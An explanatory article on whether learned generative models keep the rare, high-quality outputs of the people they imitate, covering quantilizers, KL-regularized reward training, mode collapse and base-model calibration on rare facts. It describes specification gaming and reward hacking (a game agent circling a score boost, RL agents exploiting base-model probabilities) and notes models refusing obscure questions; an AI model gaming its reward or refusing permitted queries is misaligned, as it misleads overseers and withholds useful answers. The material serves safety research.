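# Do learned generative models lose the rare outputs of the people they imitate?

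## What is the tail of a distribution, and why would a mild optimizer need it?

A generative model is a statistical model that learns from examples and can then produce new ones of the same kind, such as sentences or images. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are generative models of text. A generative model learns a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output so that all the probabilities add up to one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses the standard definition of a language model as a map from prompts to distributions over outputs. Sampling from the model means drawing one output at random according to those probabilities. An answer with probability one in ten turns up in about one draw out of ten, and two people who type the same question may get different answers.

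Language models build their outputs from tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, a program draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Developers usually make these systems in two phases. They first train a base model only to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human writing. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, more questions or the rest of a forum thread, since all of these follow questions in its training data. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards: supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of good answers, preference training towards outputs that people (or a reward model that stands in for them)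 prefer, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise a numerical reward. During reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the base model, measured by KL divergence, which is how far one distribution is from another. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learners tied in this way to a purely predictive base. Only the first phase aims to imitate people; post-training has other aims, and its effect on the imitation is a separate question.

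### Three senses of "rare"

The tail of a distribution consists of the many outcomes that are each improbable but together can hold a good deal of the probability. In English, a few words such as "the" and "of" take up a large part of any page, while the tail contains hundreds of thousands of words that hardly ever appear.

The tail is harder to define for whole texts, because "improbable" can describe the exact wording, the kind of answer or the quality of the work.

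Nearly every long text has an improbable wording. If a model gives each token in a 500-token text a probability of one half, which is generous, the whole text has a probability of 0.5^500, or roughly one in 10^150. This is as true of a routine weather report as of a great poem, so the improbability of a wording by itself carries almost no information about whether the text is unusual.

A kind of answer is rare when all the texts of that kind together have little probability. Someone who asks a model for a short story a hundred times may get a hundred different texts, ninety of them with a lighthouse keeper. Each exact text was extremely improbable, but stories about lighthouse keepers were common. Measurements of variety can disagree partly because observers can sort answers into kinds in different ways, such as by plot, method of proof, or political opinion.

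The quality tail is the small share of outputs that are exceptionally good, however probable their exact wording is. Identifying it takes a judge or a test, and a different judge would draw its boundary elsewhere. The tail matters a great deal for research, but easy tasks may hardly have one, since the best answer to a sum, for example, is also the most common.

A model can lose its variety of wording, its rare outputs or its best outputs without losing the others. If it expressed each mathematical idea in a single fixed wording, it would lose almost all its variety of wording but none of its ideas. If it always returned the textbook proof, it would lose the proofs that people seldom give, and its average quality might well rise. It would be harder to notice if a model kept producing conjectures in every branch of number theory, in about the same proportions as mathematicians do, but lost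 the few worth a year's work. Rarity isn't evidence of quality either, since much of what people seldom write is rare because it is wrong. So neither a finding that a model's stories have grown alike nor a high average score is enough to determine whether the model has lost its best research ideas.

### Why hard optimization of an imperfect measure goes wrong

Getting exceptional work out of a generative model requires picking it out from many ordinary outputs, and that requires a score. For most things people care about, the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Proxies tend to fail when someone optimizes for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) includes the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. Its score went up whenever the boat hit a certain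 boost, so it maximized the score by circling over that boost and never finished the race.

The mechanism also appears in more ordinary cases. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height and ability are correlated, so the chosen team will be better than a random one, but it will be worse than its height would suggest, because selecting for the top of a measure also selects for cases where the measure is too high. They describe a different and more dangerous case, in which hard optimization moves outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. Mild optimization may give no warning of this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. If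 large gaps are rare but not rare enough, optimizing the measure can damage the goal.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a toy case that has a short list of possible outputs, each with a known starting probability, true reward and proxy reward. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare at the start. With this proxy, the average true reward was 0.31 before any optimization, rose to about 0.67 as probability shifted towards high proxy scores, and fell back to about 0.40 with further shifting. With another proxy, which misjudged an output that was already easy to reach from the starting distribution, true reward fell from the beginning. A little optimization is thus often better than none, but this isn't guaranteed.

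*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result under its assumptions. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe and does worse than an uninformed policy would. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities, kept close to a baseline set of policies, can beat the baseline using the same proxy.

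### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Mild optimization means choosing a good option without searching for the very best one. Satisficing, the obvious way to do this, accepts any option above a threshold, but the threshold doesn't limit how extreme that option may be. MIRI's *New paper* points out that an agent could satisfice very effectively by building a maximizer to do the task. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI.) The page announced an alternative by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, which she called the quantilizer.

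A quantilizer takes a score U, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution D over actions that people have reason to trust. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the top-scoring ones that together have probability q under D, and draws one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as under D. At q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions D contains.

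Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the amount of harm from action a that the score does not measure. Proving the guarantee takes three steps.

1. The actions that survive the cut hold a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to one again, the quantilizer divides each by q. An action that had probability D(a) now has D(a)/q, and a discarded action has zero. (An action that straddles the cut gets whatever probability remains, and Carey proves that this is never more than D(a)/q.)
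2. So no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under D.
3. The expected hidden cost is the sum, over all actions, of probability times cost. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q and no cost is negative, so the sum cannot have grown by more than 1/q either.

Suppose q = 0.01, and one in a million proposals from a trusted group of researchers has a concealed flaw that would cost $10 million. A proposal picked at random then has an expected hidden cost of $10. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 100 times that, or $1,000. It reaches $1,000 only if every flawed proposal scores in the top 1%, where one in ten thousand would then be flawed. This limit doesn't apply to a maximizer. If a flawed proposal has the highest score, the maximizer picks it every time, at a cost of $10 million.

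In practice one could draw ten thousand proposals and choose at random among the best hundred. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a cruder method, which is to draw 1/q samples and return the best. The ceiling on each action's probability still holds because, with q at 1%, an action is at most a hundred times as likely to appear in the hundred draws as in one.

The argument requires the hidden cost to be small on average under D, but nobody has to know what the cost is or which actions carry it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected it, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing among only the bad ones. The guarantee gets weaker as selection gets stricter. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is k, the quantilizer's real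 performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, so halving q doubles the loss the designer has to allow for. Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best strategy among those that keep costs low in this sense, though later work disputes how often the assumptions hold.

### Using a model of people as the base distribution

Demski and Garrabrant raise the question of where the trusted distribution comes from as one of quantilization's weaknesses. MIRI suggested starting from human behaviour and giving more probability to actions that people would take more readily. A quantilizer asked to reduce cancer rates would then be unlikely to give people some other fatal disease, even if a badly specified score rated that plan highly, because people hardly ever propose such plans.

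Nobody can write such a distribution down by hand, but a generative model can learn an approximation to it. This learned distribution over what people would write or do is called a human prior when it is used as the source of candidate outputs. Base models are already close to human priors, at least for text. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, considers using an estimate of human actions in this role. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses asking the model to describe how a good person would carry out the task. A single sample from such a prompt is about as capable as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. Asking for an extremely capable person instead should make the output more capable but somewhat less safe.

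The guarantee then applies to the model's probabilities, which differ from the people's. If a model gives a harmful action a thousand times the probability that people would, the ceiling on that action is a thousand times higher too. Cohen and colleagues show that this could happen because an ideal Bayesian imitator in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out many actions that the people it imitates would never take. It has to leave those actions some probability, which an optimizer can then amplify. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model while keeping it close to Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, the trained agent did exploit such probabilities, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

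If a model instead gives too little probability to things that people do, a quantilizer built on it becomes useless before it becomes dangerous. A quantilizer can make any action, good or bad, at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. With q = 0.01 and a flawless score, a brilliant research plan that makes up one in a million of the base distribution's outputs will make up one in ten thousand of the quantilizer's. If the model made such plans rarer, they would become rarer in the quantilizer's outputs by the same factor.

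This would matter less if good research came evenly from all researchers. Exceptional work is by definition rare, and if it also comes mostly from a few people, then a human prior, which learns from everybody's writing, can learn it from only a small part of its training data.

*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives an example of how a quantilizer can fail. A person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system cannot solve them the way the person does, so when it imitates how the person fills in a grid, it usually gets the grid wrong. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its base will rarely solve the puzzle either, unless its designers let it stray very far from the base and so give up most of the protection that staying close provides. The same may be true of exceptional research. It is already rare among people, and if learning from people makes it rarer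 still, mild selection may not find it.

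## Which training objectives keep rare outputs, and which drop them?

Training adjusts a model to improve a single number, the objective, and few models reach its best possible value. Whether a model keeps rare outputs depends on which errors remain. It can miss things that people write, or it can write things that people never would, and objectives differ greatly in how heavily they penalize each error.

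### The two directions of KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, KL divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL(P‖Q) is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because it averages over draws from P, swapping P and Q can change the result. If P is the data and Q is the model, KL(P‖Q) is the forward KL and KL(Q‖P) is the reverse KL.

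Suppose 99% of people's answers to some question are of a common kind and 1% are of a rare kind. A model that reproduces the common answers perfectly and never gives a rare one has a reverse KL of log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Its forward KL is infinite, because 1% of the data has probability zero under the model. A second model reproduces both kinds in the right proportions, except that 1% of its outputs are gibberish that nobody writes. Its forward KL is about 0.01 and its reverse KL is infinite.

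Predictive training minimizes the forward KL. At each step, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaged over the data, this loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that minimizing the forward KL to any target distribution amounts to ordinary predictive training on samples from that target.

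The penalty for missing an output is infinite only if the model gives it a probability of exactly zero, which language models in practice don't do. Otherwise, the penalty is proportional to how common the output is in the data. If a type of research plan makes up one in a million of the texts and the model produces it a thousand times less often, the loss rises by about six millionths of a nat. So predictive training pushes the model towards the right probability for rare outputs, but only very weakly.

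### A model too simple for its data

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Textbooks call the forward KL mode-covering because it rewards a model for putting some probability wherever the data have some. They call the reverse KL mode-seeking because a model can do well on it by fitting one mode and ignoring the others. A numerical example shows how far these labels hold.

Suppose 99% of the data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and 1% from another centred on 8, both with standard deviation 1. The model is a single normal distribution, so it cannot have two peaks. The forward KL is lowest when the model has the same mean (0.08) and variance (1.63) as the data. The reverse KL is lowest when the model stays close to the large peak and leaves out the small one.

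| | Chance of a value above 6 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | about 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal with mean 0.08, variance 1.63 | about 2 in a million | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Normal with mean 0, variance 1 | about 1 in a billion | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The covering fit produces values above 6 about two thousand times as often as the reverse fit, but still about five thousand times less often than they occur in the data. Most of its extra width covers the gap between the peaks, so it produces values between 3 and 5 about eight times as often as they occur in the data. Its mean and variance match the data exactly, so a check of the overall spread would find nothing wrong, even though the fit has almost entirely lost the small cluster at 8.

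A covering objective also loses the tail if the model is too simple to represent it. If the model is flexible enough to represent the data distribution, that distribution is the best fit under both directions of KL. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a normal distribution behaved as the textbook labels predict, while a flexible model fitted a target with several peaks well under either direction.

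### Why adversarial networks drop modes

Generative adversarial networks, which dominated image generation before diffusion models, have no term in their objective that penalizes leaving out part of the data. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns only from how the discriminator rates the generated images. If a tenth of the real photographs show cats and the generator never makes one, the discriminator has no bad cats to reject, and the generator can raise its score by making its dogs more convincing. The discriminator may in time learn to rate dogs as likely fakes because there are too many of them, but the generator can then switch to horses without ever covering all three animals. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the first observations of mode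 collapse, in which a generator leaves out some kinds of output, to these networks.

### The target of reward training

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a reward and a base model define the target, instead of the data. Let B(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an output y, r(y) the reward for y, and Q the model in training. The objective is the average reward of Q's outputs minus β times KL(Q‖B), where the positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the base model. This penalty is a reverse KL, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes as the common choice for language models.

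The best possible Q has an exact formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof, which goes like this.

1. Multiply each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale, to get a new distribution T(y) = B(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Z is the sum of all the products, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log T(y) − β log B(y) + β log Z.
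3. Put this into the objective. The terms containing B cancel, which leaves β log Z − β KL(Q‖T).
4. Z doesn't depend on Q, and KL(Q‖T) is never negative and is zero only when Q equals T. So T is the unique optimum.

Statisticians call T an exponential tilting of B. The third step shows that training with a KL penalty amounts to fitting Q to T by minimizing the reverse KL. Rare outputs can therefore disappear either because T gives them little probability or because Q misses part of T.

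### How tilting concentrates probability

If two answers are equally likely under the base model and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, their odds under T at β = 0.05 are exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55 to 1. The better answer gets 98% of the probability and the other gets 2%. At β = 0.1 the split would be 88 to 12, and at β = 0.01 the worse answer would appear about twice in a billion draws. For a fixed β, the odds grow exponentially with the reward gap. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

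*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows what this does when people disagree. Developers usually fit the reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal to the exponential of the difference in reward. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer, the odds are 4 to 1. Tilting raises these odds to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 they become 4^10, or about a million to one. If the base model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β, and smaller values make the odds even more extreme. It also shows that the same result holds for DPO, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, because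 DPO has the same optimum.

Even weak preferences grow in this way. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At β = 0.1, odds of 3 to 2 become about 58 to 1. If the problem can only be solved with coordinates, most attempts will fail. The result holds only if the preferences fit the reward model, and when there are more than two answers, people's preferences can be circular, which no set of rewards can reproduce. Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that some sharpening can be useful. If raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, exaggerating the majority view cancels out the errors, as a vote would. In the dataset used for part of their experiments, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that may be noise. This is less reassuring for rare, exceptionally good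 answers, because the few raters who recognize one would look just like noise.

Researchers disagree about what causes the concentration. The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that keeps any variety, so removing it makes the concentration worse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that if the objective is reward alone, the best model always produces the single highest-scoring sequence. Slocum and colleagues nevertheless blame the penalty. They split it into two parts, one that favours outputs the base model finds likely and one that favours variety, and point out that a single coefficient, β, controls both. Their criticism is best read as saying that the penalty keeps too little variety at the strengths developers choose.

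*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, argues that the problem lies in the training target, so better optimization would not help. They find that under common settings, even a perfectly trained model would often put most of its probability on one type of good answer. They also argue that switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL changes the formula for the optimum but doesn't solve the problem. The forward KL penalty ties the model to the base distribution, not to the tilted target, so the model doesn't inherit the covering behaviour that comes from minimizing the forward KL to that target. The abstract published in 2026 by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious than the title and claims only that common settings "tend to" produce such targets.

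Correct answers normally get equal rewards in mathematics and programming, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal distribution T is proportional to the base model's probability for each answer times exp(r/β). That factor is the same for any two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under T as under the base model, whatever the value of β. If the base model gives a standard proof a thousand times as often as a correct but unusual one, so does T.

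### What the optimum keeps

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because their definition of a diverse target requires every high-reward output to have a high probability. A human prior only has to keep rare outputs at roughly the rate at which people produce them. An optimum that preserves the base model's ratios between correct answers does better than that, because it makes every correct answer more likely, whether common or rare. If the base model is right 10% of the time, then as β approaches zero, the probability of each correct answer approaches ten times its old value and the probability of each wrong answer approaches zero.

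Dymetman calls the end point of this process the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to its correct answers. Among distributions that are always correct, it is the closest to the base model. A quantilizer with the same base model and checker would produce the same distribution if q were set to the share of the base model's answers that are correct.

The tilted distribution T also keeps some probability on every output that the base model can produce, because the exponential of a finite number is greater than zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) relies on such a penalty, together with a bonus for variety, partly to avoid mode collapse. But T can still make an output much rarer, by a factor of up to 485 million if rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05.

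Whether training keeps rare, excellent answers depends on the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a rare answer becomes as likely as a common one when its reward is higher by β times the difference between the logarithms of their base probabilities. They tested this in a simulation with two good answers, one more likely under the base model and the other with a higher reward. The formula predicted that the higher-reward answer would become the more likely one when β fell below about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

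The same formula applies to a brilliant research plan that makes up one in a million of the base model's outputs, assuming β = 0.05 and that all the ordinary plans get the same reward.

| Reward of the brilliant plan, compared with ordinary plans | Share of outputs under T |
|---|---|
| 0.2 lower | 1 in 55 million |
| the same | 1 in a million |
| 0.2 higher | 1 in 18,000 |
| 0.5 higher | 1 in 46 |
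| 0.69 higher | 1 in 2 |

Reward training can therefore make rare, high-quality outputs much more likely, if the reward scores them highly. If raters find the plan strange and mark it down a little, training makes it much less likely by the same mathematics. A plan with a concealed flaw whose reward is 0.5 too high becomes about 22,000 times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely.

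### Where training falls short of the target

The formula describes the best possible model, but training can produce a much narrower one. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. The optimal model would have given the two answers in the same proportions as the base model. Instead, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, the more likely answer under the base model. The optimal proportions cannot explain this collapse unless the base model was already almost certain to answer 1.

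Dymetman's explanation is that a model that writes one token at a time can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, because it only has to favour a single token at each step. To reproduce all the correct answers in their original proportions, it must coordinate its probabilities wherever the answers branch, and for some checkers no such model can do this. When β is small, the reward outweighs the penalty, so training favours the model that is most often correct, even if it has lost nearly all its variety.

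His demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which leaves 9 correct sequences out of 27. He limited the model so that each token depended only on the one before it. The model therefore can't use the first token directly when it generates the third, but it can still produce a correct sequence by repeating the same token throughout. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model would have put about 49% on the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% on 000 alone.

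Fitting the same limited model to the filtered target by forward KL kept much better coverage, but only 39% of its outputs were correct, barely up from the 35% it started with. As with the two normal distributions, a model that cannot match its target either produces bad outputs or drops good ones. Forward KL is also hard to use at full scale because it requires sampling from the target, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as intractable. Developers have tried weakening or removing the penalty. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can widen coverage, but it often makes training unstable and leads models to exploit flaws in the reward or to get fewer answers right on the first attempt.

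The training path matters even when the model can represent the target. Dymetman found that a model with enough memory to match the filtered target exactly still collapsed when training started at a very small β. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

Sinha and colleagues propose a mechanism by which training on reward alone can favor common answers over rare ones. In their simplified setting, the push each answer receives is its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 60%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but the common one gets a push of 0.18 and the rare one only 0.06, so training favors the common answer although both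 are equally good. As that answer becomes more common, its push grows further.

They conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective, whatever the exploration strategy. That is too strong for training with a KL penalty, which has a fixed optimum where reward and penalty balance. They say themselves that the penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. The drift also slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the correct ones' advantage shrinks towards zero. But a run of a few hundred steps may stop long before the penalty has restored the rare answer.

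The penalty may not work as intended. Computing the exact KL divergence over all possible texts is impossible, so developers estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues examined four common ways of doing this and found that only one gives the correct gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses one of the three incorrect methods, so it does not optimize the objective from which the tilting formula follows. In another of the three, the gradient of the penalty averages out to zero, so a developer who used it would, in effect, unknowingly train without the one term that protects variety.

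## Does a model trained only to predict give rare cases their true probability?

Predictive training only weakly corrects errors on rare outputs, so we can only find out how much of their probability a real base model keeps by measuring it. The usual measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so it can look good even when the model's probabilities for rare cases are badly wrong. Comparing the model's probability for each sentence with the true one would be better, but nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence.

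Rare sentences make up a large part of the language. Statisticians gauge this with the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If the observations came in random order, each is equally likely to have come last, and the last one was new if and only if it occurs once in the collection. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, applied the estimate to web text. For runs of three or more words, the chance that the next one would be new was still substantial after ten million observations.

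### A language with known probabilities

The true probabilities of sentences in a natural language are unknown, so LeBrun and colleagues built an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained GPT2-medium, one size of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text, and then treated this model as the language itself. By definition, whatever it generates is correct, and the probability it assigns to a sentence is the true one. Its sentences read like news English, but their details don't always fit together. In one, a woman's husband is called Elizabeth Bailey.

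The researchers then trained new models on a million sentences from this language. These were GPT-2 models and an LSTM, an older type of network, with about 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers drew another 500,000 sentences and computed each one's error, which is the logarithm of the new model's probability minus the logarithm of the true probability. An error of −1 means the model underestimates the sentence's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

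Most of the errors were negative for every model, and they were larger for rarer sentences. By about its fifth pass through the training data, GPT2-medium gave both common and rare training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities. On new sentences, the errors never reached zero, and the gap between errors on common and rare sentences hardly changed. The model was evidently large enough to store the right probabilities for a million sentences, but it didn't generalize correctly to new ones.

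With more training data, up to 30 million sentences, the models' errors shrank at first but levelled off before reaching zero. GPT2-medium's perplexity fell from 25.4 to 21.6, while the LSTM's fell only from 36.5 to 35.0. A GPT2-medium pretrained on ordinary English and then trained on just one million sentences of the artificial language reached a perplexity of 20.9, but it still underestimated the probability of rare sentences.

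Probabilities must add up to one, and the models did not overestimate common sentences, so the missing probability had to be elsewhere. The researchers took the 500,000 test sentences and damaged each one up to thirty times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token. The models' estimates were about right for lightly damaged sentences but too high for heavily damaged ones and for strings of random tokens. Cohen and colleagues warned that an optimizer could amplify this kind of excess.

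The underestimation was worse when the language was more predictable. LeBrun and colleagues made four versions of the language, ranging from one that used mostly likely words to one that was nearly gibberish, and the models were most accurate on the less predictable versions. They concluded that such models spread probability too evenly over possible sequences. If so, the problem could be worse in strict forms of writing such as proofs, where few continuations are valid, but they didn't test any writing of that kind.

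### How much of this any imperfect model would show

Some underestimation follows from the mathematics. Averaged over sentences drawn from the true language P, the error log M(x) − log P(x) of a model M equals −KL(P‖M), which is negative unless M matches P exactly. Even a model whose mistakes were scattered at random in both directions would therefore underestimate on average. The informative finding is that the underestimation grows with rarity. The mathematics doesn't require this, since a model could just as well make its worst mistakes on common sentences.

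Sentence length could explain some of the error, because long sentences are less probable and errors add up over tokens. The researchers multiplied the average error per token by sentence length and found that long sentences had larger errors than this predicts. Simple accumulation therefore doesn't explain all of the error, but the check doesn't separate a long sentence of ordinary words from a short one that contains a strange idea.

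An average of logarithms can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose two rare sentences have the same true probability, and a model gives one of them 1.9 times that probability and the other 0.1 times. Their total probability is correct, so the model produces sentences of this kind as often as it should. But the average log error is −0.83, which makes them look less than half as likely as they should be. For a human prior, the total for a kind of output usually matters more than the probability of each wording. Averaging the plain ratio M(x)/P(x) over a class of sentences would estimate that total, but LeBrun and colleagues report the average logarithm. The excess on damaged text suggests that the well-formed tail did lose some probability, but it doesn't show how much.

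The models were also very small by current standards. GPT2-large, the biggest, has under 800 million parameters, and 30 million sentences probably come to less than a billion tokens, while the largest models of the time trained on hundreds of billions. On the other hand, the GPT-2 models had the same design as the model that defined the language, which should have made that language easier for them to learn than real English. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one, which they suspect also makes it easier to learn.

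### Tests on larger models

Repeating the experiment at today's scale would require training a large model from scratch on another model's output, which is expensive. The larger tests of 2025 and 2026 measure other things.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models on sentences whose words range from common to rare. In every base model, the log probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer, by an average of 2.58 points between the groups with the most and least common words. But sentences with rare words are less probable, so a perfect model would show a decline too. Without the true probabilities, nobody can tell whether the measured decline is too steep.

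Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) address the question more directly in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They studied base models of up to 72 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of GPT2-large. An accurate model should be about as uncertain when it writes as when it predicts what people wrote. To test this, they gave each model the start of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a programming solution, and measured its entropy (how widely it spreads probability over next tokens) as it continued the text. They then compared that entropy with the model's loss on the human continuation.

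As the text went on, the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising above it. The usual explanation is that a model occasionally draws an odd token, which puts it in an unfamiliar context, where its predictions spread out further and make another odd token more likely. This explanation fits the excess on damaged text in the smaller experiment.

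A model ten times as large had a gap only about 11% smaller for prose, but about 50% smaller for code. Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model that goes back to the Good–Turing estimate. If an item's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −α, the share of a sample of m items that occurs exactly once shrinks as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, and new rare items turn up nearly as fast as old ones become familiar. For code, they measured α at 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. They acknowledge that three datasets are a thin basis for this.

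Newer families of models improved somewhat faster with size than older ones. The researchers guess that this is because developers now add a late stage of training on cleaner, less diverse text. If so, the improvement may have come partly from a narrower range of writing. Their measure doesn't give the probability of any particular rare human sentence, but it does show that large base models still produce too much text that is strange by human standards.

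### Rare facts

A factual question with a single right answer is a more direct test. If a model gives that answer a quarter of the time, it assigns the answer too little probability, and we can tell this without knowing the true distribution of English.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand. People given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't inherently harder.

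To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data, and trained a second model on the rest. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the well-documented questions but hardly changed on the rare ones, where the first model had also done badly. The document counts are rough, since a manual check found that only about 60% of the matched documents contained anything relevant.

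Collecting more text seemed unlikely to solve this, because facts that were rare in one large corpus were nearly always rare in the others too. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend in accuracy with model size and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters, several million times as many as it had, to match people on facts covered by fewer than a hundred documents.

Even the largest model can't learn facts that are missing from its training data and follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the Good–Turing estimate to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in new text will be missing from the training data. A model that wrote about birthdays in the same proportions as people do would have to include these, but it could only guess the dates, and about 364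 in 365 guesses would be wrong. A model can therefore only leave such birthdays out or make them up.

Later models do know far more obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a single-author preprint from the company Pine AI, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of size. Among models of the same size, release date made no measurable difference. On the second most obscure tier, GPT-5 scored 44% and the later GPT-5.5 scored 67%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20%, but Li found that recent Claude models often refuse to answer, so their scores may understate what they know. On the most obscure tier, the best models scored 22–28%, partly through lucky guesses.

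*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scientific papers. Larger models recall less-cited papers, but each further drop in citations takes a disproportionate increase in capacity. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, also describes failures on rare and specialist knowledge that persist despite scaling.

However, part of the shortfall comes from failing to recall facts that the model has encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. First, they gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the text or answer a question about the fact, which resembles the conditions of training. If the model usually got the fact right, they counted the fact as encoded. They also asked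 about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk club). They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered all versions reliably.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Rarity had much more effect on recall than on storage:

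| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

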